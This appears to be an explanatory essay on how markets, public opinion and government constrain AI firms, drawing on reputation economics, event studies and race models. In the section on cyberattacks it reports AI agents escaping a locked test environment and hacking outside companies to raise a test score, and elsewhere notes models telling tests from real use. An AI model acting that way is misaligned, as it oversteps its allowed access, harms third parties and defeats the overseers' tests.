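# Public Opinion, Government and Market Incentives as Constraints on AI Firms

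## Ways to hold a powerful company in check

AI firms, the companies that develop advanced AI models, depend like any large company on people who can turn against them: customers can leave, investors can sell, insurers can refuse cover, staff can resign, injured people can sue and rivals can take their business. Governments can write rules for them and punish them for breaking those rules, and in a democracy voters choose the government. Like railways, drug makers and nuclear power before them, AI firms raise the question of whether voters and governments can make them act in the public interest, and whether they do so better than customers or investors.

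By late 2026, most Americans wanted AI to slow down or come under firmer rules, but President Donald Trump did not. In a poll cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast". On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same day, he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest firms and then told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

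Yet some of those executives wanted limits that Trump refused to impose. Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had been asking for more government oversight, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Trump as the leader of the opposition to them. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also disagreed with them, playing down the danger of runaway AI and arguing that each company should answer for its own products. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI could be used to build stronger AI.

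### Three kinds of pressure

Market discipline is pressure on a firm from people who can stop buying from it, investing in it, insuring it or working for it. Government oversight is the rules, inspections and penalties that public officials can impose without the firm's consent. Public opinion is what people in general think of the firm and want done about it.

Suppose an AI firm sells a bank a chatbot that gets overdraft fees wrong when customers ask about their accounts. Market discipline works quickly in this case, without government action. Customers complain, the bank reads the transcripts, and it demands a repair, withholds payment or moves to a rival supplier. If other banks hear of the trouble, the AI firm loses sales and its investors start asking questions.

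Government oversight is less direct. A consumer-protection agency collects complaints, opens an inquiry and orders refunds or a fine. It would probably start with the bank, which dealt with the customers, and leave the bank to recover its losses from the AI firm. The agency doesn't need a special AI law to do this. In April 2023, officials from four federal bodies, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, pledged to use their existing powers against violations committed through automated systems, as Hemphill and Longstreet recount in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, a 2023 paper for the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre.

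Public opinion constrains an AI firm only indirectly. Angry newspaper readers have no contract with the firm to cancel and no power to fine it, so their anger affects the firm only when it influences customers who might leave, engineers who might work elsewhere, or legislators who fear losing their seats. Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, described the commercial route in a 2018 talk. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced a backlash from the public and their own employees over uses of AI, and Leung said the firms responded because they stood to lose users and staff. The political route, through elections and legislation, is slower.

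Lawsuits are partly private and partly public. An account holder who sues over fees has private reasons, but the judge's authority and the rules on who must pay are public.

### Harm to strangers, hidden harm and harm that nobody can undo

The overdraft case makes the market look more effective than it generally is, because the people harmed are paying customers, they can see the mistake on their statements, and a refund fixes it. If any of these facts were different, the relative strength of the pressures would change.

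Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes every fee correctly, but fraudsters use the same underlying model to write convincing letters to pensioners who bank elsewhere. This is an external harm, or what economists call a negative externality, because it falls on people who are neither the AI firm nor its customers. The bank, which is the AI firm's customer, has no complaint. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was referring to this kind of harm when she compared AI to dumping chemicals in drinking water. People downstream of a chemical plant aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere, and someone with authority over the plant has to act for them.

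Market discipline can even work against safety, because investors apply pressure to protect their own returns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described a chief executive who announces that the company won't release its next system until researchers know how to control it. The investors would fire that executive, and "no good would come of it", as printed in Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*.

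Pressure from customers, the press and government can all fail at once when a fault is hidden. If the chatbot steered some applicants away from the cheaper loans, in a pattern that showed up only across many thousands of conversations, the applicants would not know to leave, the newspapers would have no story, and the agency would receive no complaints. Government can compel a firm to open its records, which a customer usually cannot do, but disclosure will not explain a model's behaviour if the developers themselves cannot explain it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models act as they do.

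Irreversible harm matters because most penalties, including refunds, fines, damages and lost elections, come after the event. The threat of them may deter a firm, but they repair only what money or a change of policy can repair. Russell therefore wants firms to demonstrate safety before release, and in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* he pointed out that makers of aeroplanes and medicines already have to. A bank can also insist on tests before it buys a model, but it will test for wrong fees and has little reason to pay for tests of what the model might do to everyone else.

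How much weight irreversible harm deserves depends on whether AI could cause it, and people disagree about that. Hemphill and Longstreet asked in 2023 whether any existing AI could threaten humanity and answered "Not really"; they were concerned about misinformation, bias and plagiarism, while Russell is concerned about extinction. Much of the disagreement over who should control AI firms comes from this disagreement over what the firms might do.

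### Government control and democratic control

Government control means that officials can tell a firm what to do, while democratic control means that what the firm must do follows what voters want. The distinction mattered in late 2026, although writers on AI policy often treat the two as one. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* quoted Trump's September statement that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Taken literally, he was describing a very pure form of government control, the discretion of one official, yet he opposed limits that most voters favoured.

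Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, called government policy and voters' stated wishes on AI "massively out of sync". He did not expect the Democrats' victory in the November midterms to close the gap by itself, because the president can veto what Congress passes. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, blamed deeper causes in *Slippery slop*. She argued that money in politics now stops even popular bipartisan bills, and that judges strike down policies meant to protect people from corporate abuse. If Khan is right, voters can have little influence over a government that has ample power over AI firms.

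Hemphill and Longstreet use a scale from earlier work on regulation. It runs from industries governed only by market forces to industries owned by the state. The scale measures how much control the government has over a firm, but not whether voters get what they want. For example, a state laboratory that reported to a secretive ministry would be at the state-owned end of the scale, yet the public would have little influence over it.

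Public pressure seems to be a form of democratic control without government, but a weak one. In the backlash of 2018, the firms gave ground to public feeling although no official forced them. This control is weak because a bank with a large contract has more influence on an AI firm than a thousand pensioners do, and people who neither buy from the firm nor work for it have hardly any. In an election, each person has one vote. Democratic control determines whose judgment prevails, but it doesn't guarantee good policy, because voters can misjudge a risk or notice it too late.

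### Who should take the lead

Leung made one of the clearest cases that firms should govern AI. In Leung's account, legislation soon goes out of date because it treats technology as if it stood still, a state's authority stops at its border while the problem is global, and officials who do not understand a technology tend either to restrict it out of fear or to do too little too late. AI firms, Leung argued, have the engineers, see what is coming and already work across the world.

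Leung based the argument on the profit motive, not on companies' kindness. Clumsy regulation is expensive, so a firm gains by behaving in a way that gives governments no reason to impose it. The talk's best example came from biotechnology. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening customers' orders for malicious purposes, and the US government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years later.

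Leung added that firms cannot pass laws and that outsiders are often better at checking compliance, so firms could lead but would not be enough on their own. In answer to an audience question, Leung also admitted that some companies care about safety and ethics while others do not and "can get away with it". This admission is more damaging, because one careless firm may be enough to cause severe harm to people outside it. The argument from the profit motive has also weakened since 2018, for a reason nobody could have foreseen then. It relies on firms fearing regulation, and they have much less to fear under a president who promises that none is coming.

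Hemphill and Longstreet reach a similar conclusion through "soft law", meaning codes, standards and guidelines that create expectations courts won't directly enforce. Industry can write and revise these faster than a legislature can pass a statute, and they cross borders easily. They think governments should therefore let industries define their own best practices. They concede that soft law lacks effective enforcement and can provide a justification for bad behaviour sooner than a formal process would. They also report that researchers see most promise in combining industry rule-making with government oversight, which makes their position more moderate than their title suggests.

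House Speaker Mike Johnson put it more bluntly in September 2026, saying that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never have passed laws on medicine, energy or aeroplanes. Lieu has the stronger argument, at least about aims, because legislators can require an off switch without knowing how to write the code for one.

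Those who put government first argue that the firms' expertise, though real, gives them no right to choose which dangers strangers must live with. Russell told Fortune (2026) that governments which let private companies gamble with every human life are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". Warren holds that existing laws already apply to frontier models and that Congress should add to them. Khan names existing laws, including product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest firms. But this remedy depends on Congress and the courts, which Khan's own article describes as failing at this kind of work.

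In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman propose combining government and markets. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman co-founded and runs the organisation Fathom. They describe a technical deficit, which is that governments lack the knowledge to turn a demand such as "make AI safe" into workable requirements. They also describe a democratic deficit, because the firms that have this knowledge have no mandate to choose values for everybody else. They therefore want the state to set the outcomes, bind every firm to them, say who is liable for harm, and license private bodies to devise the tests and do the checking. Their model is American finance, where a private organisation, FINRA, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

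They also argue that insurers cannot price the risk of AI until the law establishes who pays for the harm, so this part of market discipline cannot start without government. Anyone who would leave the matter to markets has to answer that point. Their case is weaker on democracy, because they write as though a government standard expresses a public decision, which Wiblin and Khan dispute.

Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, also belongs in this camp. He still believes in "market-like forces", and says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. He has a stake in this claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, granted the effect but objected that a firm that leads in order to set an example also draws its rivals into a faster race. Amodei no longer relies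 on example alone. His proposals would give the government authority to block models that fail safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Five tests

These positions are hard to compare because their supporters praise different virtues: speed, expertise, legitimacy and force. Five questions make it possible to compare all forms of pressure, whether they come from a customer, a court or an electorate.

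1. Do the people who apply the pressure learn of the harm? The bank finds out about wrong fees within days. It may never hear of the defrauded pensioners.

2. Do they have the power to stop it? A customer can end its own contract, and the firm can go on selling to everyone else. A regulator with authority to block a release can stop the product altogether, provided that its authority covers the firm and its penalties are large enough to matter.

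3. Do they act in time? Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Haste has a cost as well. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology whom Hemphill and Longstreet cite, observed in 1980 that people can control a technology most easily when they know least about the damage it will do, and that by the time they know, control is slow and expensive.

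4. Whose interests do they serve? Investors look after their returns and customers want a product that works. Officials may serve the public, a party, a president or the industry itself.

5. Can the firm bend them? An AI firm can lobby, fund election campaigns, threaten to move, or set up an oversight scheme of its own so that nobody else feels the need to. Khan reads Meta's self-governance projects, which began around 2018, as attempts of this last kind, and points out that jury trials later revealed that the company had been concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Hadfield and Freedman, who are friendlier to private governance, give the same warning: a voluntary scheme can drain political support from a binding one.

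## Pressure from customers, investors and staff

A bank that catches its chatbot misquoting fees can switch to another AI firm, and the chatbot's supplier knows this. Economists have long asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without a court or regulator, and Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out the conditions in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Much of their reasoning also applies to others who can leave a firm, including its investors and staff.

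### When a reputation is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler make assumptions that favour the market. Customers cannot judge a product's quality before buying it, beyond a bare minimum, but they discover it afterwards and tell one another at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them for good. Klein and Leffler also assume that nobody can sue and that managers care only about money.

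Even when customers are certain to find out, such a firm will still cheat them if competition has pushed the price down to what the good product costs to make. The firm then earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by giving them up. It makes more by selling shoddy goods at the full price until customers notice. Customers who expect this refuse to pay for anything above minimum quality, and the better product disappears from sale.

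A price above the cost of making the good product solves the problem, because a firm that stays honest then earns a profit on every future sale and risks losing all of it by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money". They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than other workmen of equal skill because people trusted them with precious metals.

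The condition is short enough to write down. Let π be the yearly profit of an honest firm, *r* the rate at which it discounts the future, and *S* the extra profit from skimping once. A profit of π in every future year is worth π/*r* today, so the firm takes care if *S* is smaller than π/*r*. Klein and Leffler assume that customers always find out. If they find out only with probability *p*, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the firm takes care only if

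*S* < *p*π/*r*.

Suppose that an AI firm could save $2 billion by cutting short the tests on a new model. There is a 30% chance that customers would find out and leave, and the firm would then lose $1 billion of profit a year. At a discount rate of 10%, those future profits are worth $10 billion today and the expected loss is $3 billion, so the firm runs the tests. At a discount rate of 50%, the same profits are worth only $2 billion and the expected loss is $0.6 billion, so the firm cuts the tests short, as it would at any rate above 15%.

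An AI firm that expected the market to be decided soon might discount its future at 50%, an interest rate no healthy company pays. Its reputation ten years from now would then be worth little to it today, because its customers may have no comparable alternative if it wins, and it will have little profit left to protect if it loses. Klein and Leffler discuss the extreme case in a note. When everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, no price is high enough to keep it honest. Customers expect it to cheat at the end, so they stop paying extra in the period before, which removes its reason to be honest then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end does less damage because the firm always has some chance of further sales to lose.

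The chance of detection matters just as much. Even at the lower discount rate of 10%, the firm in the example skimps once that chance falls below 20%, which is a real possibility for well-hidden faults.

Klein and Leffler add that a firm can reassure its customers by spending money on things it could not resell, such as a brand or a shop fitted out for one tenant. The firm loses this investment if it cheats, as it would lose a deposit. By this standard, an AI firm's data centres are a weaker guarantee than their cost suggests, because other companies would rent the chips. The firm's name is a better guarantee because nobody else could use it.

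### Share prices after crashes and recalls

Airlines and carmakers are a fair test of the theory that customers punish unsafe firms, because their accidents are hard to hide and most of the victims are customers. There is less reason to expect a market reaction when the victims are not customers, as with pollution. Economists test the theory with event studies, which measure how a firm's share price moves, relative to the market, when news breaks. If investors think customers will leave, the price should fall by the value of the profits they expect the firm to lose.

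Airlines carry insurance against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they can't insure against losing passengers afterwards. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found little or no fall in demand after crashes that happened before the United States deregulated its airlines, and only weak signs of a fall after later crashes. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with the total cost of a crash to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report that the average loss was $4.5 million. They compare this with a temporary loss of demand equal to about 15% of one month's revenue, or roughly $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The $40 million is revenue rather than profit, and either amount is a modest penalty for an accident that can kill everyone on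 board.

Investors seem to care who was to blame. In a 1989 study of airline crashes, Mitchell and Maloney found that share prices fell only when the airline was at fault. This supports the reputation theory, since passengers have no reason to leave an airline that did nothing wrong.

*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) examined how crashes affected the share prices of other airlines. If frightened passengers switch airlines, the closest competitors of the crashed airline should gain, and if they stop flying, every airline should lose. The share prices showed signs of both. Switching gives airlines a stronger incentive to be careful than a general fear of flying does, because with general fear part of the penalty falls on careful airlines.

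The best-known evidence for a strong penalty comes from product recalls. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) estimated how far a company's value fell when it recalled a product. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) reports that for major car recalls the fall was nearly seven times the direct cost. If that is right, a carmaker whose cheaper part leads to a major recall could lose far more than the cost of the repairs.

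Marcus and Bromiley then repeated the analysis with somewhat different data and methods. They found a similar fall over the two days around a recall, but almost no effect over ten days. A longer window also includes more unrelated news, so this result doesn't prove that the loss vanished. More convincingly, they found that most of the effect came from two short periods in the 1970s and from one company, Chrysler, which was then at risk of bankruptcy. A manager at a healthy carmaker would therefore have had little reason to expect a penalty.

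Share prices reacted more strongly in those two periods, when Congress had tightened the law or officials sympathetic to consumers had taken office. Investors were apparently responding, at least in part, to what the government might do next, so some of what looks like market discipline depended on regulation.

A fall in the share price deters managers only if they notice it and draw the right conclusion. Ford's financial officer told researchers that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it over the Pinto's fuel tank, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. Marcus and Bromiley also cite a study of alleged corporate crimes in which more than 40% of the individual share-price reactions were positive. An executive who looked at one case at a time could easily conclude that investors didn't mind. Whatever the size of the share-price penalty, it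 did not end defects, and American carmakers recalled more cars than they produced between 1972 and 1977.

### A model of an AI firm and its buyers

Many people use AI through a company that did not build the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks who pays for safety in that arrangement. In Tsoy's model, one AI firm sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the AI firm bears none of this loss directly.

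The game has four steps:

1. The AI firm decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates separately with the AI firm over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for, using data from its own business.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so the AI firm knows at step 1 that agencies will pay more for a safer model at step 2. This higher fee is the firm's only reason to spend money on safety.

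An agency's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the amount of safety data the AI firm uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The term *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* scales the extra cost from too little training, and β determines how fast training reduces that extra cost. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the AI firm's general data help an agency less than the agency's own data.

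Each agency has a target for total safety training and adds to what the AI firm has provided until the total reaches that target. If the firm does more, the agencies do less, but the total never falls.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise industry profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. The agency gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not. Under Tsoy's formulas, the target is about 50% above the level that is best for industry profit when there are five agencies, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equals 1.

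More competition does not always mean more safety. Going from two agencies to five, with everything else unchanged, lowers each agency's target by about 17%, because each one sells less and so gains less from making every sale a little safer. The industry's preferred level falls even faster, so the agencies can be above it and still spend less than before. With enough agencies, total safety training can rise again, because the AI firm can charge many buyers for the same work.

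The AI firm itself may spend too little on safety training. Better training of the shared model helps every agency, and together they would be willing to pay for more of it. But each agency bargains alone and keeps part of the gain, so the AI firm collects only a share of the value it creates. If the firm has half of the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and faces a ρ of 0.5, it will use only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit, as long as the agencies do some training of their own. The agencies then make up the difference themselves, so safety costs more but does not fall. If they do no training, any shortfall passes to their customers.

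Tsoy also examines regulation. In the model, a compulsory minimum never reduces safety spending, but a very strict one can cut profits so much that the agencies abandon AI or the AI firm leaves the market.

These results apply to a narrow range of cases. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only lower-impact errors that more data can reduce at a predictable rate. The model also assumes that safety training never makes a system less useful, and that AI does not let one agency drive the others out of business. Its measure of what is good for the market includes consumers' gains from the products but not the direct harm they suffer from accidents. So Tsoy's finding that the agencies spend more than is best for industry profit doesn't show that they spend enough for everyone else.

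### What customers can enforce

Business customers want to avoid losing money themselves. A travel agency will insist that its chatbot not give unqualified legal advice, since the agency loses money when it does. The agency can test the chatbot for this, and can ask the AI firm to train it further or do the training itself. Tsoy's model gives good reason to expect customers to be effective against errors of this kind.

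Customers put less pressure on AI firms when they cannot tell which firm was responsible for a problem. A traveller who gets bad advice from a travel agency blames the agency and may never learn whose AI model it used. Klein and Leffler point out in a note that when customers can't identify a product's maker, the whole industry bears the loss from one firm's poor work, and quality declines. Tsoy similarly assumes that AI firms escape direct blame because they do not fully control how buyers train and deploy their models.

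Making it easier to switch suppliers would not necessarily help. Customers could threaten to leave more credibly, but AI firms would have to compete harder on price and so would have less profit to lose. In an extension with several AI firms, Tsoy has to assume some obstacle to switching, such as money a business has already spent on adapting to one model. Otherwise the firms would undercut each other until none of them made a profit from serving customers, which would bring back Klein and Leffler's problem of the firm with nothing to lose. Under Tsoy's assumption, competition lowers fees but leaves spending on safety unchanged.

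Customers may also want what the public objects to. In 2020 Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped providing facial recognition to law-enforcement agencies. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, attribute this to combined activity by nonprofit groups, the public, governments and the companies' own managers. The agencies were the customers and had been happy to buy the technology, so it is hard to describe the outcome as a success for customer pressure.

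### What investors can enforce

Shareholders can vote against a company's directors or sell their shares. Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing leaves public shareholders with little power except to sell. According to Fortune's account of the October 2026 filing, a trust whose members may not directly own the company's stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote.

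Public shareholders could still push the share price down by selling. That would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the wealth of any employees who held shares, but it would not by itself remove anyone from office. This could be good or bad for safety, because a reckless chief executive would have as little to fear from these shareholders as the cautious one in Russell's example. Safety would then depend on the judgment of the founders and the trustees, whom neither the investors nor the public chose.

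In November 2026, Nvidia's investors reacted far more strongly than airline shareholders ever did, though not obviously in favour of better conduct. Nvidia is not an AI firm, but AI firms depend on its chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. He resigned after reports about his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at a large Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 17 November the board said that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do so.

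The $1 trillion loss followed Huang's departure, so investors may have been reacting to losing a chief executive they valued rather than punishing misconduct. An event study could not easily separate these explanations, because other news arrived in the same days. On 16 November, for example, the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' access to restricted chips through overseas data centres. If investors did mainly want Huang back, the fall in the share price gave the board a reason to reinstate him and so undo the most visible act of accountability in the affair.

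The president's role makes it just as hard to separate market pressure from government pressure. Trump lobbied a private board without using any law or regulation, and it reversed a decision it had announced less than a week earlier. Nvidia changed its conduct under different pressure. Before Huang was due to testify to House and Senate panels in early December, the company announced new measures to comply with export controls, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. The timing suggests that the prospect of questions from Congress was at least part of the reason.

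### What staff can enforce

Employees are better placed than customers or shareholders to learn of a problem early, and some are hard to replace. They have also won concessions on matters where customers had no complaint. In 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense classify the content of drone video under Project Maven. Workers protested, the press reported it, and management withdrew from the project. Cihon, Schuett and Baum attribute the withdrawal to both the protests and the press coverage, and it is unclear whether the protests would have worked without it.

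A more recent case involved political spending. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, and planned to give the same again. In June 2026 the group helped to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Brockman dropped the second donation amid what NDTV Profit called "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. The donation that staff helped to stop was large compared with the group's midterm spending of at least $54 million, but Brockman had already given the first $25 million and Bores had already lost.

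In both episodes, outsiders could see the decision and management could reverse it without too much harm to the firm. Slowing development of a firm's main product is much more to ask, and some employees who wanted it have left instead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

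A resignation can inform the public, and it may deprive a firm of knowledge that it cannot easily replace. It also removes someone inclined to object. If cautious employees leave and the firm replaces them with people who worry less, each departure weakens the next protest. Those who stay may also have money at stake, because employees who own shares gain from the firm's growth as other investors do.

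Staff pressure is also limited because it works on one employer at a time. Employees who persuade their own firm to slow down do not slow its competitors, and may help them. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, took account of this by asking the US government, rather than the signatories' own managers, to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

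## Harm to outsiders and the race between AI firms

If reputation works as Klein and Leffler described, companies should lose much more business after cheating their customers than after harming outsiders, who have no business to withdraw. Economists have tested this with event studies of fraud and pollution.

### Fraud and pollution

Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. They measured how much market value each company lost after the press first reported the case, and compared that loss with its fines, restitution and other legal costs. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning lost future sales and the higher costs of dealing with wary partners. The average company lost $60.8 million of market value. Legal costs made up only 5.5% of that, or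 about $3.3 million, according to a news release from the University of Washington.

This remainder includes everything except legal costs. When a company has overstated its profits, for example, part of the fall is investors correcting a share price that was too high. That may inflate the estimate, but lost business would match the legal costs even if it made up only about 6% of the remainder. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Karpoff used these results to argue that the market keeps businesses honest and that tighter regulation would cost a lot and achieve little.

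His later work on pollution supports a different conclusion. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured how each company's share price changed over the two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the first report was of an allegation. But in the cases with known penalties, the legal costs, including clean-up, averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the shares lost only 0.62%, according to the asset manager Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, so the legal costs were more than enough to explain the loss. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained unexplained, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

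*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the study, gives the likely reason. When an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, fishermen downstream suffer, but the company's customers still get the same metal coating.

Deterrence therefore depended mostly on legal penalties, which were erratic. Lott and colleagues found no robust link between the size of a penalty and the size of the firm or the nature of the violation. The average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, but half were $600,000 or less. A manager deciding how much to spend on prevention could expect a modest penalty in most cases and occasionally an enormous one, but could not tell which to plan for.

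Customers and investors may have come to care more about the environment since then. Flammer (2013) examined environmental news about all publicly traded US companies from 1980 to 2009, and found that share prices fell significantly after reports of irresponsible behaviour and rose after reports of responsible behaviour. But expected fines also lower share prices, so a fall alone does not show that customers stopped buying. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) again separated reputational losses from legal penalties, using newer data. The falls in share price had become smaller, and the part due to reputation was still insignificant. Average legal penalties had risen, but more slowly than the companies' market values, so the only effective deterrent had become relatively weaker.

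### Cyberattacks and pandemics

Deliberate misuse of a frontier model resembles the electroplater's dumping, and some customers may even see a successful cyberattack as proof of the model's skill. The pollution evidence suggests that investors would mark down the AI firm's shares by roughly the damages and fines they expected it to pay. That amount could be very small, because the firm would have to pay only if investigators traced the attack to its model and a court held it responsible.

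If someone started a pandemic with the help of AI, it would kill the AI firm's customers and shareholders as well as strangers. Surviving customers and shareholders would have strong reason to abandon the firm, but that would be too late to prevent the harm, and the damages would exceed the firm's total assets.

Accidents are different, because they can reveal a fault that also threatens customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The incident gave businesses information about the risk of letting such agents into their own computers. Some economists had made a similar argument about pollution, that illegal dumping might lead customers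 to doubt the quality of a company's goods, but evidence from share prices gave it little support. The argument is more plausible for AI agents, since an agent that breaks into a stranger's network could do the same to a client's.

### A model of the race

Even an AI firm that wanted to protect outsiders might fall behind a rival that cared less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so every precaution slows a team down.

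The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know their own or each other's capability and choose the same safety level *s*, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is ε*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds a risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain exceeds the loss as long as *s* is above one half,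 so both teams settle at one half and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team wins and sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, it chooses *s* = 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because if it were any more careful, a rival that dropped all its precautions could overtake it. When capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, the average lead is one third, so the average risk at *e* = 1 is 67%. This extra knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind gives up nearly all its precautions.

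The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. Raising µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, always lowers the risk. With µ = 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions, because cutting corners would gain them too little.

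A team in this model counts the disaster it causes as a total loss, so the danger doesn't depend on firms ignoring harm to others. AI firms that bore only part of the loss would have even less reason to be careful. But the model has no customers, no courts and only one finish line, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down.

Its result about knowledge may also be misleading for firms trying to hold back together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. A firm that cannot see what its rival is doing has less reason to trust the rival's promise to slow down.

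The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes similar pressure in practice, warning that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. It also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Good tests therefore need more ingenuity and probably more time, which a firm in a close race is reluctant to spend.

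### The calls of September 2026

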